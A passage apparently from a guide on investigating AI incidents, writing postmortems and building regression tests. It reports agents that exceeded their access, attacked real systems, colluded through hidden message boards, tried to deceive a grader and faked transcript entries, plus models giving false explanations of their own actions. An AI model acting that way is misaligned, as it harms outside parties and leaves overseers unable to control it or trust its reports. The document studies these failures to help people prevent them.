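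Suppose that an agent wrongly decides that its surroundings are fake in 1% of real tasks, and that it does serious harm in half of those. It would then do serious harm in one task in 200. Re-creating the incident in simulation can give a rough estimate of how often the agent does serious harm once it believes that nothing is real, but how often it wrongly forms that belief has to be measured from logs of real use.

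When a model may suspect that it is being tested, bad results are much more informative than good ones. If it attacks a simulated stranger, the team has learned that some circumstances lead it to attack. But the team learns very little about how the model acts when it suspects nothing if it behaves well after remarking that the situation looks like a test. A report of a re-creation that produces no bad behaviour should therefore include how often the model mentioned being tested, and give separate results for runs with and without such remarks. This separation is imperfect because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

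Teams can also make the test harder to recognise. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a measure of how easily Petri's transcripts can be distinguished from real use, and a study of whether giving the simulator access to real deployment resources makes them more realistic. For many products, replaying real interactions is simpler. When the pharmacy replays a customer's question with the original prompt, documents and settings, the model receives the same text as in live use, so the text contains no new clue that this is a test. Replay covers only situations that have already happened, but that is often enough when a chatbot has given a wrong answer.

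## Finding the cause and writing the postmortem

Once a team can reproduce a failure, it can run experiments on it. The experiments have to show which part of the system to fix, because the team can easily mistake a change that merely coincided with the complaints for the cause.

### A procedure for finding the cause

The team first lists every change, starting well before the first complaint. The list covers model versions, prompts, harness builds, serving software and data. It should also include changes people tend to forget, such as experiments on a few users, traffic moves between servers, and the removal of old workarounds. A customer of a hosted model should ask the provider for the same list.

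Next, the team compares affected and unaffected traffic on every field in its logs, such as app, model, region, hardware and session age. If one app gives bad answers but the same model works well when developers call it directly, the cause is probably in the app.

The team then takes the failing version and an earlier one that worked, and swaps one component at a time between them. If there are many changes, the team can keep halving the list, as it does when shortening an input, but this can go wrong if two changes cause the failure together.

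To confirm a cause, the team has to make the failure disappear by taking the suspect out of the failing version, and appear by putting it into the working one. Suppose the online shop whose agent promised a refund it hadn't made compares its October and November versions, starting each run just after the refund tool times out:

| Version | False promises in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Everything from November | 30 |
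| November, with October's model | 28 |
| November, with October's prompt | 31 |
| November, with October's harness | 3 |
| November, with October's memory notes | 4 |
| Everything from October | 2 |
| October, with November's harness | 5 |
| October, with November's memory notes | 4 |
| October, with both | 29 |

The model and the prompt make no visible difference. Removing either the new harness or the new memory note nearly ends the failure, but adding only one of them to the October version rarely causes it. The new harness drops the first messages, in which the customer asked the agent not to promise anything until the money had left. Without those messages, the agent follows the "Reassure" instruction in the memory note. If the team had tested only removals, it would have blamed whichever of the two it tried first. The table leaves out the serving software, which only the shop's provider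 can swap.

Swapping two components together makes it harder to tell which one changed the model's behavior. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt. This shows that the two together can have a large effect, but not whether the harness or the prompt was responsible.

### Three product changes that looked like one decline

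In March 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began to complain that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

| Change | In effect | Models | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Less intelligent answers |
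| Old reasoning deleted from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd tool choices |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic started investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation. Neither its staff's use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

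The faults appeared in Claude Code and two related products, but not when developers called the models directly through the API. That ruled out the models and the serving software, leaving the settings, the harness and the prompt as possible causes.

Anthropic cut the reasoning effort deliberately. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen, and in internal tests medium effort had been much faster and only slightly less capable. Users could switch back, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. There was no defect to fix, and Anthropic reversed the decision because customers preferred better answers to faster ones.

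The deletion of old reasoning was a bug. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that Claude can refer back to why it made each edit. When a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, it cleared all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning for the current task disappeared. Claude kept working with less and less record of its decisions. The deletions also stopped the service from reusing stored input, which is probably why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

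This bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and employees' daily use. It appeared only in sessions that had been left idle, which short tests never create. Two unrelated experiments also hid it inside the company. One ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how reasoning appeared on screen, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

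Rolling back the effort setting on April 7 would not have ended the complaints, because the idle-session bug was still active for another three days. A team that expects one cause could easily conclude from the continuing complaints that the setting had been harmless and put it back.

The prompt change was a line instructing Claude to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure each one's effect, a method called ablation. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line.

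A drop this small is hard to detect. If it means a fall from 80% of tasks solved to 77%, a team would need about 2,900 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. With 500 tasks per version, the team would miss the drop about four times in five. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the number needed. Even then, a finding of "no regression" means little unless the team says how large a regression its test could have detected.

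Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. It will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, continue the ablations, and restrict changes meant for one model to that model. Changes that might make Claude less capable will get a longer trial period and a gradual release.

Anthropic also reran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. Given the surrounding code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not, so the company is giving the reviewer access to more code. This result is encouraging, but it is only one case, and Anthropic doesn't say how often the reviewer flags harmless changes.

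### Three server faults at once

Claude had also given worse answers in August and September 2025, that time because of server faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs, all of which may have affected Sonnet 4 in the same week.

| Bug | Began | Known reach | Main clue | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing sent short requests to servers set up for very long inputs | August 5 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Large differences between platforms | Fix deployed September 4 |
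| Servers produced characters that didn't belong in the answer | August 25 | Opus 4 and 4.1 for three days, Sonnet 4 for eight; no share given | Thai or Chinese text in English answers | Rollback on September 2 |
| Servers sometimes dropped the most probable next word | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5 confirmed, Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 suspected | A small test program gave correct results on ordinary processors | Rollbacks from September 4 |

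The change just before a spike in complaints may not be the one that introduced the fault. The routing bug had been active for more than three weeks before August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. Complaints jumped that day, but engineers didn't immediately connect them to such an ordinary change.

The share of requests also understated how many people the bug reached. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Routing was "sticky", meaning a user's later messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

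Anthropic doesn't explain exactly how its engineers found the routing bug, but comparing platforms would have pointed to it. The bug affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% on Google's. A fault in the model itself should have appeared at similar rates everywhere. The misplaced characters were easier to trace because the symptom was distinctive and occurred only on Anthropic's own service, on servers with Google's TPU chips.

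The problem of dropped words took the most work. In December 2024, engineers had noticed that the most probable word sometimes disappeared at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they found a cause. Parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit, so different parts could rank different words first. The engineers fixed this and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. A fast, approximate method of finding the most probable words could give badly wrong answers, but only with some batch sizes and model setups. The bug also appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were on.

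The engineers eventually reduced the bug to a short program that gave correct results on ordinary processors, which showed that the fault depended on the TPU software. Anthropic switched to an exact method, which by then was only slightly slower. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but sensibly rolled back the change there too. A postmortem should list such a cause as suspected, because nobody made the failure appear and disappear.

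Anthropic's evaluations missed all this partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on live systems. The following March, its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems users reported. Those faults were in the product, not the servers, so better server checks may have worked as planned and still missed them.

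### When no line of code is wrong

Swapping components can also trace a failure to the model itself, where there is no faulty line of code to find. In its first report on the Claude models that attacked real systems during hacking tests, published on July 30, 2026, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. It took the models' written reasoning at face value and concluded that they had believed their targets were simulated.

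Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have relied on Claude's statements alone to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. It now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning.

A simple experiment supports the charge of bias. Anthropic showed each tool result from Claude Mythos 5's transcript to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. These copies judged 79% of the results to be probable signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The model could recognise the evidence but interpreted it differently during the task.

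The model's answers also depended on when and how Anthropic questioned it. When Anthropic paused the transcript soon after the model had committed to its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged a possible real-world effect. By the time the model published the malicious package, almost none did. Telling the model that its answer was a private note raised the share that did from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%.

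None of this proves the model was lying. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading. Tools that examine the model's internal activity found weak signs of unspoken doubt, but these tools can produce false descriptions.

A model's stated reason is best treated as a hypothesis to test. If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought its target was fake, stronger evidence that the target was real should have stopped it, but in resampling most such evidence did not. The model's answers to follow-up questions need the same care. Claude Opus 4.7 said in 75% of its answers that it was authorised to access the company it was attacking, but when Anthropic then asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that nobody had. The wording of the second question may have led the model to that answer, so neither reply is good evidence of why it acted. Anthropic still trusts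 written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That is a reason to read them first, but a postmortem shouldn't report the model's explanation as the cause until the team has tested it.

Anthropic then searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of the bias but found no single root cause. Milder forms appeared in about 2% to 3% of training episodes but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that training wasn't consistently rewarding them. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. Many of these episodes came from faulty tasks whose intended solution was unavailable.

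Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included early training tasks that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle. It released the version without those tasks because staff found it much more usable and its slightly worse alignment scores were within normal variation. Anthropic now regrets that decision and thinks that leaving out the tasks probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

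A team can sometimes prevent this kind of behaviour by changing the harness instead of the model. Anthropic gave its research model a command for abandoning a task that had become impossible, and told it there would be no penalty for using it. When Anthropic restarted the model near the point where its target had gone offline, the model gave up within four turns in every run and did not attack strangers, although its tendency to persist remained.

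### What the postmortem contains

A postmortem is for readers who weren't there, so it should begin with a timeline. The timeline lists the start of the fault, the first warning, detection, containment and repair separately, because the gaps between them show where the response was slow. The impact section states how many people the failure affected, how the team counted them, and what the team couldn't count.

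The causes section separates confirmed causes from suspected ones and describes the experiment behind each. For a model's behaviour, it gives the failure rate and the conditions that produce the failure, rather than a defective line of code. It should also explain why reviews and tests missed the problem. A section on what went well is useful because a later reorganisation might otherwise remove a safeguard that worked. If a support agent at the shop noticed the false refunds only because she compared chats with the payment log by hand, the postmortem should say so, so that the check isn't lost if her job is automated.

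Actions need a named owner, a date and a check that they worked. For the shop, they might look like this:

| Action | Owner | Due | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep customers' instructions when the harness shortens a conversation | Harness lead | December 4 | Run the saved case 300 times with no false promise |
| Block refund promises that the payment log doesn't support | Payments engineer | December 8 | Simulate 50 timeouts; no customer receives a promise |
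| Remove memory notes that tell the agent what tone to take | Support manager | December 11 | A colleague reads 100 random notes |
| Alert staff when promised refunds exceed actual ones | Monitoring engineer | December 15 | Run the alert on November's logs; it must fire on the first bad day |

Someone other than the owner should run the check, and the incident stays open until it passes. "Improve testing" would be a poor action because nobody could tell when it was finished. Anthropic's promises in April are more specific, but its published account gives no dates, and "a larger share" of staff using the public version could mean almost any number. The company may have set targets internally.

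### The Hugging Face break-in and the search for one root cause

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, while taking a test of their hacking skills called ExploitGym. OpenAI's technical report gives a timeline that starts two months earlier:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 8–13 | Agents in training begin to leave one another messages on an internal server that supplies software packages |
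| May 26 | Agents reach the internet without permission; an internal team sees some of this and the messages |
| June 26 | Agents in a hacking test gain administrator access to the package server |
| June 27 | A security alert leads responders to the test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| July 4–5 | The server fails under the agents' traffic; responders find the break-in, take it offline and save its storage |
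| July 7 | Hacking tests resume after repairs |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, links it to Hugging Face, tells the company and begins containment |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

A common way to find a root cause is to ask what would have prevented the incident. Here, changing any one of several things might well have prevented the attack. Some of the test's tasks were impossible by mistake, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. The package server had unknown vulnerabilities and connected agents that were supposed to be isolated. The main model was unusually persistent and had been trained while the earlier message board existed. The responders also could have stopped the test on June 27.

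People who name a single root cause tend to pick one from their own field. A security engineer would name the vulnerable server, and an alignment researcher would name the agents' willingness to attack. Fixing only the server would leave the same agents looking for another way out, as they did in July after OpenAI repaired the first weakness.

The opposite mistake is to list fifteen contributing causes without showing which ones matter. A postmortem should rank the causes by how many future incidents each fix would prevent. Some technical faults have one obvious cause, such as the code that kept deleting Claude's reasoning. Even then, the reasons the fault was found late are different from the reasons it happened, and they are often more useful to know because they apply to other bugs.

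AI agents that repair systems will make causes harder to separate. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects companies to let agents respond to outages without waiting for a person. He worries that an agent will meet a problem it can't solve and that its repairs will make things worse before anyone steps in. Investigators would then have to understand both the original fault and the agent's attempts to fix it. The timeline should list every repair the agent tried, including those that seemed to do nothing.

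### Blameless review and accountability

Many software companies aim to write postmortems without blaming individuals. Reviewers assume that people acted reasonably given what they knew, and ask why a bad decision looked right at the time. They avoid blame because people who expect punishment hide their mistakes, and an investigation depends on what people are willing to admit.

A blameless review of the June 27 advice would ask why knowledge of the agents' messages hadn't reached the people who needed it, a month after another team had seen them. Blaming the on-call staff for letting the test continue would leave the next person on duty with the same information. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detection and response did not recognise the significance of the messages. It plans to centralise its incident response, which addresses the failure to share information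 more directly than disciplining anyone would.

Critics object that people have little reason to be careful if nobody is ever blamed. The objection is most convincing for senior people. An executive who repeatedly ignores warnings to meet a release date has made a choice, unlike an engineer who misreads an alert at night by mistake, and a review that attributes both to "the system" protects the executive. A company can also use blameless language with outsiders, who never agreed to it. CyberScoop reported that fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more details about the Hugging Face incident and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

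The two aims are compatible if different people pursue them. The review finds causes and assigns actions, and a separate process deals with deliberate harm, concealment or repeated recklessness. Regulators and courts decide what the company owes to others. In July, Anthropic said that many factors had contributed but that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That position is reasonable, but its weakness is that readers learn that Anthropic and its testing partner misunderstood each other about internet access without learning how.

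### A proposal from medicine

Hospitals have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where doctors examine cases that went badly to change how they work. In *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) propose the same for AI used in patient care. They want reviews to be "blame-free but not accountability-free", so each must end with a corrective action, an accountable owner, a timeline and a follow-up plan. The group that runs the reviews should be independent of the people who develop the AI or manage the vendor.

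The doctor or nurse who notices a problem records only the basic facts, including what the AI wrote and what a safe answer would have been. Investigators add technical details such as the model version and logs if they can get them. If they can't, the review goes ahead anyway and treats the missing records as a weakness to fix. Reviewers then classify the case in four steps, as in this example about methotrexate, an arthritis drug that patients normally take once a week and that can be fatal if taken daily:

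- **Trigger:** the patient's records gave no schedule, and her pill bottle said "daily".
- **Mechanism:** the AI accepted the bottle's instruction and didn't recognise the danger.
- **Clinical pathway:** it recommended a daily refill, which could have severely harmed her if the doctor had agreed.
- **Corrective action:** fixed software rules check how often the patient takes the drug, and a pharmacist reviews high-risk refills.

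Separating the trigger, mechanism and consequence stops the reviewers from choosing between "the AI was wrong" and "the doctor should have checked". The form would suit other fields too. At the shop, the trigger was a timeout, the mechanism was a lost instruction combined with a misleading note, and the consequence was a customer waiting for money nobody had sent.

There is little evidence yet that the method works. Two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications across five cases, but both had helped write the proposal, and the cases were written as demonstrations, not taken from hospital records. Mui and colleagues call for trials across institutions. They also note that American hospitals can get legal protection for documents from qualifying safety reviews, which helps people speak openly. An online shop or an AI developer can't count on that protection, so its lawyers may want the postmortem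 to contain as little as possible.

### Independent investigation

A company that investigates itself decides which questions to ask and which answers to publish. For the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR, the independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at its offices over three visits. OpenAI and the outside investigators published their findings on August 26, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

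METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) adds a great deal to the company's account. The investigators had about 1,300 full transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The attack was mainly meant to reveal how the automated grader worked so that the agents could deceive it, not to steal answers. Locking away the answers would therefore not have removed the main reason for the attack.

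The agents had also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts because they wrongly believed the grader would read them. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls. The ones METR found were all small, obvious experiments, but METR could not rule out better-hidden changes. Investigators of capable agents therefore have to check that a transcript is genuine before they use it to explain an incident.

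People could not have analysed so much material in six days, so METR gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents overlooked a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between datasets in another. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR acknowledges that its method would not have been robust if the analysing agents had been deceptive. Given the time limit, it had good reason to accept this risk, but it could have reduced it by having another developer's model read the material as well.

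The inquiry was limited mainly by its scope. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the agents' conduct, including their instructions, reasoning, collaboration and attempts at concealment. They left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were effective, and how well OpenAI had investigated and planned its repairs, so readers can't judge from METR's answers whether the advice of June 27 was reasonable. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI is reviewing its handling of such warnings separately. The security company CrowdStrike validated key findings of the technical report, but it did so as OpenAI's adviser.

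OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's text, and it limited verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR was free to say whether the cuts mattered and reported that, apart from those it marked, none removed anything important to its conclusions. Disclosing a cut does not restore the missing evidence, however. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was not an incident inquiry, METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers of such a report have to take its conclusions largely on trust.

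OpenAI gave METR free use of its models, worth about $400,000, but no other payment. METR still depends on companies for access, and it says that not wanting to discourage future invitations affected some of its editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Air accident investigators don't face this problem because the law gives them access even if an airline disliked their last report.

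Voluntary inquiries can still improve. Anthropic's agreement with METR on its own cybersecurity incidents runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and allows employees to share confidential information. A company could go further and agree on scope, data access and redaction rights before an incident, when it doesn't yet know which terms would suit it.

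## Turning an incident into a regression test

A new version can undo an earlier fix. The online shop's agent, which had promised refunds it hadn't made, now keeps customers' instructions when it shortens a conversation, but someone rewriting the harness to save tokens could undo that change. A regression test runs on each new version to check whether a known failure has returned. The case saved from the investigation is a good start, but a new version may pass it and still make the same mistake when a customer phrases the request differently.

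### From a saved case to a test

The team first states the behaviour that must not recur. "The agent must not say that an action has succeeded until a tool confirms it" is about right. "The agent must not promise €84 for order 58213" is too narrow because it doesn't cover cancelled orders or changed addresses, and "the agent must be honest" is too vague to grade. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests checking the wording by whether two experts who grade the same run separately reach the same verdict.

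The team then reduces the case to the conditions that mattered in its experiments. For the shop, these are the timeout, the missing early messages and the memory note "Reassure". If the failure seems to depend on the length of the run, the team should keep the long version too.

Next come variants that share the cause but not the wording, and cases where the opposite behaviour is right.

| Case | What differs from the incident | Right behaviour |
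|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | Say that the refund has not gone through and pass the case to a person |
| New wording | A polite customer asks in Spanish about €12 | The same |
| New error | The tool returns "service unavailable" instead of timing out | The same |
| New action | The timeout happens while the agent is cancelling an order | Say that the cancellation is unconfirmed |
| Opposite | The refund tool reports success | Confirm the refund |
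| Opposite | The payment log shows that the refund went through yesterday | Confirm it and don't send a second one |

Without the last two cases, an agent could pass by never confirming anything. Anthropic had this problem with web search in its chat product. It needed to test questions that call for a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. Testing only the first kind could produce a model that searches for almost everything.

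The team has to test whether a variant shares the cause. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a language model explain why agents had failed particular tasks. They then built "sibling" tasks that kept the suspected trigger but changed details such as the subject, the data or the output format. For 48 of the 119 explanations they tested (40%), the error did not recur in any sibling. Only 20 met their criterion for a recurring behaviour, which required at least three siblings, with the error recurring in at least two-thirds of them. The shop should therefore run each variant on the old version and replace those that never fail.

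Some variants can be tested without an agreed right answer. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends metamorphic testing, which checks whether the results of two runs relate as they should. For example, if the shop changes only the customer's name, the agent should be no more likely to promise a refund. The paper also notes that there is not yet a comprehensive framework for testing systems whose answers vary.

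### Building the grader and proving that the test works

A program is the best grader when it can do the job, because it grades the same output the same way every time. When the shop needs a model, for instance to decide whether "you'll see it soon" counts as a promise, Anthropic advises asking it a separate question about each quality and allowing it to answer "unknown". Anthropic also prefers grading the result rather than the exact sequence of tool calls, since agents often find valid approaches that the designers didn't expect.

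People then label a set of runs without seeing the grader's verdicts, and the team compares their labels with the verdicts. The set should include at least 59 known failures, the same number a team would plant to test a log search. AISI revised its monitor for cheating several times to reduce false positives, then checked it against cheating that people had found by hand. AISI still treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

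The grader's false positives also matter when the tolerated failure rate is low. If a grader wrongly fails 1% of good runs, a flawless agent has only a 22% chance of passing 149 runs in a row.

Before adding the test to the suite, the team has to see it fail on the old version. This step is easy to skip because everyone already believes the old version was bad. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes an assistant with 827 automatic checks, 67 of which had run no code for months but passed every time. Wu found them after deliberately breaking the system to test a new check, which still passed.

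Huang and colleagues also require that a known good solution passes the test and that an agent that does nothing fails it. These controls are necessary but miss many flaws. Across 1,451 attempts to build a test, a separate review found 565 in which a shortcut would earn a pass without the intended work, and 323 in which the checker didn't evaluate the result that the task asked for. A person should therefore try to pass the shop's test by cheating before any agent takes it.

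Language models can draft tests quickly, but they may copy the fault into the test. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) describes an experiment in which models wrote tests for 145 past code changes injected with a total of 60,780 faults. Depending on the setup, the tests enforced 8.4% to 16.9% of the faults, so they would fail if someone later corrected the code. The tests enforced faults more often than they revealed them. Because the experiment simulated a developer who accepts the tests unread, it shows the danger of skipping the check on the old version, but doesn't show that using a model to write the first draft is dangerous.

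The test needs a pass threshold and an owner. A course page from Anthropic assigns writing the test to the team that owned the incident, because that team knows what went wrong. A central team can run the shared test infrastructure. The owner updates the test cases when the product changes, decides what to do if the test fails just before a release, and should have the authority to hold the release.

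### Three kinds of test

| Kind | What it checks | Incidents that suit it | When to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check in code | A rule that a program can decide | Harness bugs, missing limits on tools, private data in logs | Every change |
| Graded behavioural test | One answer or decision, repeated many times | Wrong advice, flattery, false promises | Every change of model, prompt, memory or retrieval |
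| Full agent scenario | A long run in a simulated environment | Break-ins, evaded limits, harm that builds up over many steps | Before a release |

The bug that kept deleting Claude's reasoning in idle sessions belongs in the first row. A test could leave a session idle for an hour on a simulated clock, send two messages and count the blocks of reasoning that remain. The test doesn't need a model's response, so one run is enough. The pharmacy assistant's advice about ibuprofen belongs in the second row. The attack on PyPI belongs in the third because momentum seems to have mattered, and the model might never build it up in a single decision.

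Exact checks can also grade what an agent produces. In an example on Anthropic's course page, a coding agent at an insurer has to add logging to a service that reports the status of claims. The test sends a made-up claim through the new code, with a customer's name and phone number in a free-text field, and checks whether either appears in the log. An existing policy script misses the leak because nobody has tagged that field as private. When someone shortens the agent's instructions and removes a line about logging, the test fails and blocks the change.

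Replaying an incident exactly makes a poor test of a fix. If the shop's test returns the recorded result of every call, including the refund tool's, a new safety check inside that tool never runs and can't change the outcome. Chawla and Koul solve this with a method they call cut-point replay, which takes the model's first reply from the recording and runs the tool and everything after it with the new code. On six recorded incidents, including a refund whose amount matched the order number instead of the price, the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the fixed code every time.

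They also deliberately introduced 192 small errors into the fixed tools. The tests caught 51 of these, including every one that let the recorded unsafe action through, while tests that replayed everything caught none. Most of the missed errors had no effect on the recorded input, so a team needs several recordings to test the same fix properly. The results show that the mechanism works, but the test agents were small, so the results are a poor guide to how many faults it would find in a real product.

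### How many runs a verdict takes

Suppose the shop's test has 15 cases in which a tool fails. The old version makes a false promise in 12% of runs, averaged over the cases. The shop decides to tolerate 2%, because its new check against the payment log should stop the remaining false promises before customers see them.

An engineer runs the new version 20 times and sees no failures. If the failure rate were still 12%, the chance of that would be 0.88^20, or 7.8%. If the fix had only halved the rate to 6%, the chance would be 29%. Twenty clean runs are therefore weak evidence that the fix works. They are almost no evidence that the rate is below 2%, because a version that fails 2% of the time would pass all 20 runs about two times in three.

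By the run-count formula used for reproducing a failure, the shop needs 149 clean runs to be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%, because 0.98^149 is 4.9%. Ten runs of each case make 150. But this rule also rejects many good versions. One that fails just 0.5% of the time has less than an even chance of passing. The shop can make the test fairer by running it longer and allowing a few failures:

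| Rule for passing | Passes if the true rate is 12% | 6% | 2% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failures in 20 runs | 7.8% | 29% | 67% | 90% |
| No failures in 149 runs | Almost never | 0.01% | 4.9% | 47% |
| At most 2 failures in 313 runs | Almost never | Almost never | 5.0% | 79% |

An average over cases can hide one bad case. If one of the 15 cases fails 30% of the time and the other 14 never fail, the average is exactly 2%, so the shop should also look at each case separately. At a true failure rate of 2%, fewer than one case in a thousand would fail three or more times in ten runs, so three failures in the same case deserve attention whatever the average is.

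Comparing two versions takes even more runs, because both rates are uncertain. Say the fixed version fails 2% of the time and a later update raises this to 6%. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% significance level, each version needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs. With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.06, this is 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0564) / 0.0016, or about 370. With only 149 runs of each version, the shop would miss the rise more than half the time.

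*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes adding a third verdict, inconclusive, to pass and fail. If the shop sees three failures in 200 runs, the 95% interval for the failure rate is 0.5% to 4.3%. The 2% limit lies inside that interval, so the result is inconclusive and the shop needs more runs. This is better than forcing a pass or a fail, but someone still has to decide whether an inconclusive version can be released while the runs continue. It shouldn't be released if the failure could kill someone.

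The tolerated failure rate also depends on how often the situation arises. If 50 customers a day run into a failed tool, an agent that makes a false promise in 2% of those cases will make none on only 36% of days. For a dangerous answer, even 0.1% may be too high, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. A rule in code that blocks the answer is then more useful than a longer test, though the rule needs its own test.

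### False alarms, reruns and cost

A large suite raises false alarms even if each test is good. If 200 independent tests each have a 1% chance of failing a sound version, the chance of at least one false alarm per release is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%, and the average is two. People who see a false alarm at nearly every release will start to ignore alarms. Anthropic admitted in August 2026 that its human reviewers had dismissed some training environments that automated monitors had correctly flagged, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

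The shop could make each test stricter about raising an alarm, cutting its false-alarm rate to about 0.026%. That would bring the chance of any false alarm down to 5%, but the tests would miss more real faults. It is usually better to rerun a failed test from scratch and block the release only if it fails again. This cuts the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the suite to about 2%, though a test that detects a real fault 80% of the time will detect it twice in a row only 64% of the time. For severe faults, one failure should be enough to hold the release until a person has read the transcripts.

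The team has to decide in advance when engineers may rerun a failed test. If they may rerun it until it passes, a version with a fault that the test detects 80% of the time has a 49% chance of passing within three attempts.

Sequential testing saves runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The statistician Abraham Wald's method keeps a running score. To tell a failure rate of 12% from one of 2%, each failure adds ln(0.12 / 0.02), or 1.79, and each clean run subtracts ln(0.98 / 0.88), or 0.108. The version being tested fails if the score reaches 2.94 and passes if it reaches −2.94, which keeps both kinds of error at about 5%. Two failures in the first seven runs are enough to fail it, and 28 clean runs at the start are enough to pass it.

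This is far fewer than 149 because the question is easier. The score shows whether the old fault is back at full strength, but a version that fails 6% of the time would pass roughly half the time. The shop could use the shorter test as a quick check on every prompt edit and run the longer one before a release. Stopping an ordinary test early because the results look good isn't justified in the same way, since its error rates hold only if the team completes every run.

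Sequential testing cut the number of runs by 78% in Bhardwaj's experiments. The savings matter most for full agent scenarios. Bhardwaj estimates that each test of a 50-scenario suite, with 100 runs per scenario, would cost $25,000 to $75,000, at $5 to $15 per run. A hundred runs are about enough to detect a fall in the pass rate from 90% to 80% if the team already knows the old rate precisely. If both rates are uncertain, the formula above gives almost 200 runs of each version. Bhardwaj's own 7,605 runs cost only $227, or three cents each, so the experiments didn't test the method on agents that cost $5 to $15 per run.

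Bhardwaj also reduces each transcript to a short list of measurements, such as which tools the agent used, and tests whether their pattern has changed. In the experiments, this detected 86% of changes that a pass-or-fail test missed. But a changed pattern may be an improvement, so it's a reason to read the transcripts rather than block a release.

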